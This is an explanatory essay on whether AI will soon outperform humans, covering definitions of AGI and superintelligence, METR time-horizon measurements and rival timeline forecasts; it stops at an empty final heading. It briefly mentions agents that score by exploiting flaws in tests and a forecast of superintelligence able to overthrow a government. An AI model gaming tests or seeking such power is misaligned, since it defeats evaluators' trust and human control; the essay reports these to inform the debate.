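# Whether AI will soon outperform humans at logic, strategy and creativity, and how to prepare for superintelligent systems working alongside people

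## What it would mean for AI to outperform humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, planning a delivery route or writing a letter. For most of its history, its successes were narrow. A program could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. That changed in the early 2020s with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model now answers legal questions, writes software and drafts poems, and many researchers and company heads expect such systems will soon be better than people at reasoning, planning and creating. This forecast often comes with advice that society should prepare for these systems and learn to work alongside them rather than fear them.

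Nobody can judge the forecast or the advice without knowing what "better than people" means. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" defines nothing in theory, because no one has settled which humans and tasks to compare, or how much time and computing power to allow. That seems fair as a point about theory, but in practice people regularly compare programs with humans and learn something from it, as long as they state which comparison they made.

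### Better than whom, how often and at what price

The same system can beat the average person, tie with a working expert and lose to the best person alive. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale for this in 2023, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes: a general system might reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, then the 90th, then the 99th, and finally exceed all humans. Skilled adults are a demanding comparison group. Most people cannot translate at all, for example, so a translation program at the 50th percentile of skilled adults would beat nearly everyone. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving both the same tasks, instructions and tools. They caution that even the 99th percentile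 of such a sample may miss the full range of human ability. The sample would presumably leave out the people we mean by "the best humans".

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the party claiming success usually picks the tasks. The result may be sound but still cover only what that party chose to test.

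A system can also do something brilliantly once and fail at it the next time. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one task can give very different results, especially when the task has many steps. A system that gets each step right nine times in ten will finish ten steps without error only about 35% of the time. Unreliability matters much less when someone can easily recognize a right answer. If a system solves a problem on one try in five, ten independent tries will produce at least one solution about 89% of the time, and the user can discard the failures.

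Price also matters, because an AI that outperforms an expert but costs a thousand times as much changes little outside the laboratory. That cost may fall quickly, however. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

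Being able to do a task is different from doing it in the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, it spreads into widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so AI may not take as long.

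Chess shows how a system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats humans on strength, reliability and price. It is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, gained up to 44 points on the Elo scale that rates chess players. But it has not replaced human players. Chess.com, a site where people play one another, announced in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* that its membership had grown two and a half times since December 2022. Winning games also doesn't require understanding every position. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected puzzles that humans can solve but superhuman programs cannot, and found that a team of AI players with different styles solved more of them than a single AI player did.

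Stockfish cannot discuss a contract or write a recipe. The general models that can do those things have been much worse at chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 language models through more than 800 games, and none beat a program that plays at amateur level. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Newer models may well do better, but these results are why "AI is superhuman at chess" and "this AI plays chess badly" can both be true in the same year.

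### Logic, strategy and creativity

For this forecast, logic means reaching conclusions that someone else can check. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, and finding the fault in a computer program is another. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning in nearly the same way, as drawing valid conclusions and making inferences by applying logical principles.

Strategy is choosing actions under uncertainty, often against or alongside others making their own choices. A poker player does this, and so does a company deciding whether to enter a market before it knows what its rivals will do. Luck can make a good strategy lose or a poor one win, so a single outcome reveals little about the quality of the choice. Most real decisions happen once, but games can be played thousands of times, which is one reason researchers have used them so heavily.

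Creativity is producing what is both new and valuable. Value is the harder requirement, since even a random string of words is almost certainly new. Burnell and colleagues observe that judgments of quality are subjective and vary by field, especially when a work has entirely novel features. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Creativity is not one of them, but they propose testing some of the processes behind it, such as the ability to generate many distinct ideas. Strategy has no entry of its own either, though planning, problem solving and social cognition all appear. Of the three abilities in the forecast, only logic closely matches something their scheme would measure directly.

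### How current models are made and tested

A language model starts as a very large network of adjustable numbers. Its developers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust the numbers to improve the network's prediction of each next word or word fragment. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and many patterns of reasoning, because the text contains them.

Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the system tries things and the training procedure adjusts it toward whatever earns a higher score. AlphaZero, the DeepMind game program that Zahavy and colleagues built on, was trained only this way. It began with random settings and played chess against itself, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. From those results alone it learned which moves were worth considering and how promising each position was. For a language model, the score may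 come from software that verifies proofs, tests that a program must pass, or ratings of its answers by people or other models.

Some tasks are checkable, meaning that someone can verify the result quickly and clearly, as with a proof or a program that must pass tests. Others are judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, where the result is disputed or takes a lot of time or money to assess. Whether a task is checkable has little to do with how hard it is. An unsolved problem in mathematics may be harder than any hiring decision, but a proof can be checked, while two managers can disagree for years about whether they hired the right person. Logic is mostly checkable. Strategy is checkable in games but mostly a matter of judgment elsewhere, and creative work nearly always depends on judgment. Because reinforcement learning requires a reliable score, AI should improve fastest on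 checkable tasks.

Improvement is also easiest to see on those tasks, because researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that need a way to mark the answers. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score near the maximum, and it can then no longer be used to tell them apart. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Scores can mislead before then if the questions and answers have leaked into the training text, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test questions to stay private.

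Researchers increasingly test AI agents, which are models running inside software that lets them act, for instance by browsing the web or executing a program, look at the result and continue toward a goal with little supervision. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, though they acknowledge that a model then oddly seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. The added software can greatly improve performance. AlphaZero's network plays about 1,000 Elo points below the complete system when it chooses moves without the search program that looks ahead. By the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind should expect to score roughly one point in 300 games.

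### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues define it as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's founding charter. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the serious gaps.

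Surveys of AI researchers have defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in different ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks, such as jury service, for which being human is itself the qualification. An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), set a much lower bar, requiring only that HLMI "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." Sarma and colleagues in one passage attach this older wording to results from the newer survey. Forecasts can change greatly with small changes in wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead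 of all tasks, the predicted date was more than sixty years later.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are bad at much that a single brain does easily, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom's looser 2014 version requires a system to think far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest."

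Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence even more strictly than Bostrom does, so a system that meets his definition could fall well short of theirs. They require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. He gave the example of squirrels, which remember the locations of thousands of acorns. No person can do that, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter. This is a good objection to ranking intelligence on a single line from mice to geniuses. It is weaker against the definitions above, which compare systems with people on each of a long list of tasks and don't require a combined score. Kelly also argued that a general-purpose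 mind cannot outperform specialized ones because engineering always involves trade-offs. Even if that is true, a general system could lose to specialized machines at every task and still outperform people.

### How to read a forecast date

Forecasters usually report a median, the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. It is normally later than the single most likely date, though the two are easily confused. An invention cannot arrive before today, but it could be delayed by decades or centuries, and the chance of such long delays makes the median later.

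Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, and averaged the curves. The forecast median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. For example, if a single curve has shape 2 and scale 6 years and starts in 2026, the most likely year of arrival is 2032, but the chance of arrival by then is only about 26%. The median is 2036 and the mean (the ordinary average) is 2038. Real answers can be much more spread out. For one question in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Both surveys asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the dates leave out the chance of, say, a large war.

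### The two disputes

People disagree about when AI will outperform humans and about what to do in the meantime, and a position on one does not settle the other. Some expect AI to surpass the best humans at nearly all cognitive work within a few years, in part because it will speed up its own development. Others expect this to take decades, or think the abilities will arrive piece by piece, with no single moment when AI overtakes humans.

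Some people think society should expect superintelligent systems and concentrate on adapting to them. Others want developers to slow down or stop until they can show that such systems are safe. Sarma and colleagues argue instead that governments should prepare for a range of possible futures without waiting for agreement on when such systems will arrive.

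## The case that AI will surpass the best humans within a few years

The people who expect AI to surpass the best humans within a few years include heads of AI companies, independent forecasters and researchers who would much rather it took longer. Most of them make roughly the same argument. AI systems have improved steadily as developers gave them more computing power, better training methods and more time to reason, and developers are still doing so. AI has also begun to do AI research, which should bring the next improvements sooner. Once it does that research better than the best people, it should work out how to surpass them at everything else.

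### Growing inputs and a feedback loop

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, puts GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and GPT-4's at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as many. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning and let models work through problems at length in writing before answering. Benchmark scores have risen accordingly. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Both tests are now saturated, but Astra still has room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, where it scored 72.6%.

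Spending has not slowed either. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the year's new computing power was going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The computing power needed for a given AI task also keeps falling, so the same amount can do more.

More computing power alone might eventually bring AI past the best humans, but most people who expect this within a few years are counting on AI to do AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. If each turn of the loop is faster than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating.

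The loop could stall if there aren't enough chips to run experiments. Even a million AI researchers would achieve little if they were mostly waiting for hardware. Davidson answers that extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into this limit. That rules out the strongest versions of the objection, but the limit could still slow progress later. The same evidence moved him strongly toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an explosion afterward.

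### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

To predict when AI will surpass the best humans, forecasters need a measure with no maximum score. The one they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

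METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An AI agent attempts the same task six times. Software scores most of the work, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

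An agent's time horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its odds of success double whenever the task length halves. Its odds are even at 40 hours, 2 to 1 at 20 hours, and 4 to 1 at 10 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of success, so its 80% horizon is only 10 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 24 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. However, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at stricter standards to grow at similar rates too.

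The 40 hours in a 40-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can also succeed reliably on some 40-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

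Wijk and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

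The start and end points give a rough check. Wijk and colleagues measured OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Growth from 110 minutes to 40 hours is about four and a half doublings in roughly a year and a half.

### Extending the trend

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. To go from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach that length in about 20 months, or by mid-2028 counting from November 2026. At the older seven-month pace, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030. If the method is sound, the choice of pace changes the date by less than two years.

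This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises faster than exponentially. But growth that will later level off also looks exponential at first. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can easily increase its reinforcement learning budget tenfold while that budget is small, but not once it makes up much of the total. As of November, the slowdown had not appeared.

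The calculation also treats each doubling as equally hard, when some were easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. This casts some doubt on the early part of the trend but not much on the recent part, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and progress has been faster since.

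The human times are less certain than the chart suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to test it. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times for those tasks are estimates. Errors of this kind have a limited effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about four months at the current pace. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's harder tasks drew stronger human workers,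 which would also affect the doubling time.

A more serious doubt concerns METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR also compares AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who takes longer than an experienced employee would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle the companies' own work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. If that gap held steady, it would set the forecast back by about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing. On this evidence, the 20-month figure is a reasonable guess for well-specified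 software work and too early for most other work.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It forecasts three milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
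- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** arrives when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes close to superintelligence, which has to be much better than those experts.

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts then moved later, and around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, the easiest of the three milestones, was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved those medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than the group had assumed.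 Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

That last change exposed a weakness in the method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that August. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they track the excess above 1. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival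 in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would move the arrival to about November 2027. People may well overrate how much a tool helps them, but a constant exaggeration would not by itself produce such rapid growth.

After combining this with revenue and time horizons, the three forecasters still disagreed considerably. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. They used the same model and much the same data, so most of that difference comes from judgment.

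On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all the authors now expected a SAR in 2027, with each giving TED-AI a chance of between 35% and 65% before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a SAR only a 50% chance before 2029. The largest single reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They tried several ways of turning this and other evidence into a date:

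| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on an index of benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
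| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates span only about a year and a half, but the methods are not independent. Several extend the same burst of progress, and much of the data comes from one company. The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the least trust because it comes from a small and extreme share of the model's simulated futures. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November. The forecasters say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and they have reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. Several of the simpler methods may instead give dates that are too late, since they leave out any further speedup as AI automates more of the research.

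The same post calls for the industry to pause, or at least slow development sharply, because the group thinks the companies are not on track to align a SAR.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work.

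Part of his reason was evidence from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI research. Much of the rest was AI's progress in mathematics. He says that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

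The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is little sign of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel agrees, but takes this to show how much AI can do without those abilities, since it still solved a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI research needs them even less, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. He attributes much of the field's progress to persistence and to combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier.

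This is a good argument that AI research is easier to automate than it looks. Its weak point is that a new training method can take much more computing power to check than a proof, because the method may show its worth only in a large, expensive run. Davidson warns that some of the most important methods may work only at a scale nobody has yet reached. In that case, chips would limit the pace of research no matter how many ideas AI produced.

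In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel maintains his old criticism, saying it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work. His forecast requires only that AI first become very good at AI research, and that this research then remove AI's other weaknesses.

### Predictions from inside the companies

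By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. That January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that his company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word." These companies raise money on the promise of such systems, so their leaders have a commercial interest in making the systems sound close. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else. The AI Futures Project sensibly gives insiders' predictions a little weight, because if nobody at the companies thought that AI could take over their coding by 2029, that would be good evidence that it won't.

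Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety organization, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In a debate later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Ege Erdil, put the chance at around 20%.

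## The case that it will take decades or arrive piece by piece

Erdil gave a high number for someone on the skeptical side of a debate. He works at Google DeepMind and expects AI to take over all human work eventually, with 2040 as his median estimate. Others who reject the fast forecasts also disagree with him. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the economy will take decades to absorb AI, however capable it becomes. Kevin Kelly doubts that any single system will do everything better than people. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, think these models lack something that more of the same training won't supply. Evidence against one of these views may not refute the others.

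### Erdil's doubts about a software-only explosion

In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil traced most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion that needs no more chips and little new real-world data. It requires the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research to continue until AI is many factors of ten more efficient. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil gives such an explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Even if AI speeds up research considerably, as it already seems to be doing, the loop can still stop early.

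An intelligence explosion could stall because, as Davidson pointed out, some methods work only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the examples of the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. AI researchers limited to small experiments might wrongly reject such ideas. Data could also run short, or AI could excel in the laboratory and disappoint outside it, though Davidson doubts that either would stop an explosion. Kokotajlo likewise expects automated research to solve AI's need for huge amounts of data fairly quickly. He assumes that AI can do this with the chips and data it has, which Erdil doubts.

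The 2040 date also reflects an older view that better software is not enough. When Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in April 2025, they thought AGI was three decades away. Metacast's summary of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), gives their dates as 2045 or later and reports that they stressed complementary innovations, more hardware and the wider economy. Erdil's date has therefore moved at least five years earlier in 19 months, if he means roughly the same thing by AGI and full automation.

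He currently gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. If an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation well before 2040, it accounts for about 20 of those 50 percentage points. The other 30 come from the 80% of cases with no early explosion, so the chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases is only about 38%. Two years without an explosion should therefore push his median past 2040.

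Erdil also predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots doing simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Neither achievement would therefore count against his view. A better test is whether progress at some company speeds up several times over while its stock of chips barely grows. So far companies have added chips and automated research at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

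### Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of and that changes society over decades. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

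Much like Sarma and colleagues, they separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the building of products that use it and from the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Adoption is the slowest step because organizations may have to reorganize work, retrain staff or wait for a change in the law. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI makes those hours a quarter more productive. Even if AI had done all of that work instantly, it would have freed at most 3.5% of people's working time. Use has surely grown since, but a smarter model can still have little effect on an economy that seldom uses it.

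Slow adoption may also hold back the technology itself. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to put it to work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes tests of whether AI agents get the same task right every time, cope with small changes in their surroundings, know when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can repair. Across about 24 months of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability by these measures rose only five or ten percentage points. METR's finding that 80% time horizons grow about as fast as 50% horizons does not contradict this, because an agent can succeed at longer and longer tasks four times out of five and still be unable to tell when it has failed. The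 talk came before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may have done better.

Narayanan used software engineering as his main example. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then test, deliver and take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing and debugging took up only about a third of the work before AI. If AI made that third instantaneous, engineers would finish projects at most 1.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo's estimate that engineers already work twice as fast with AI exceeds that limit. Either one of the estimates is wrong, or AI is already helping with the planning and testing, which Narayanan thinks it doesn't affect.

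His position on an intelligence explosion has become more guarded. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes him as saying that AI improving itself would not be an exception to the usual slow pattern. In the July talk, he said instead that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denies that it would lead automatically to superintelligence. Even a superintelligence would face limits on what it could achieve in the world. Testing a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead. But a system that designed better drugs than any chemist could still be superintelligent while its drugs were being tested.

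A sharper objection is that AI might not have to wait for existing institutions to change. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. If it will, new companies run by AI could compete with the old ones without retraining anybody. Narayanan answers that letting AI own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI was aligned, and that governments should prevent it. That may be good advice, but it makes his forecast of slow change depend on a political fight that he admits will be hard.

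In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a nonprofit, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between its abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an early test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents, and they plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. They also want to remove some of the obstacles they describe, for example by making drug testing faster, which would shorten the timetable they predict.

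Benchmark scores cannot settle this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Likewise, an impressive new model does not refute it. Narayanan's talk suggests a better test. For now, he says, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work where mistakes have serious consequences, or run without supervision. Widespread use of agents with all three would count against him, as would the rapid disappearance of whole occupations. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate." Fully automating one job would prove little, but automating several within two or three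 years, including some in regulated professions, would be hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades.

### Kelly on many kinds of intelligence

Besides objecting to the phrase "smarter than humans", Kelly predicted that there would be hundreds of different artificial minds, many of them better than ours in some respects, but that "no one entity will do all we do better." He compared them with industrial machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group outperform people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

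The comparison to a crane is weaker than it looks, because a crane's size and weight make it bad at threading needles, while one computer can run a chess program and a translation program without making either worse. A general model can also use specialized tools. An AI agent that plays poor chess alone plays superb chess when it can run Stockfish. Since 2017 the field has mostly moved toward single models that do many jobs, though the best chess player is still a specialized program.

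Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, only that the resources put into it were. METR's time horizons now provide some evidence of exponential growth in performance, though Kelly could fairly answer that the length of a software task is one dimension among many.

He was more prescient about the limits of thought. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. In his example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He applied the same point to AI that designs better AI, which would need experiments and data as well as ideas. Erdil doubts the software-only explosion for much the same reason.

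AI's present abilities are uneven, which fits Kelly's view. Models solve famous mathematical problems but still struggle with jobs that teenagers do on weekends. Theahura expects this unevenness to disappear, because a company can always pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI does badly and train the next model on the recordings. That should work for many ordinary jobs, but the argument is less convincing for work that few people do well or whose quality nobody can judge from a recording.

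Kelly said that discovering a universal measure of intelligence could prove him wrong. A more practical test would be to have skeptics write a long list of tasks and see whether one general system, using any tools, beats the best people at nearly all of them. If new models instead caught up with people on some tasks but trailed on others for years, "piece by piece" would be the better description.

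### LeCun and Marcus on what language models lack

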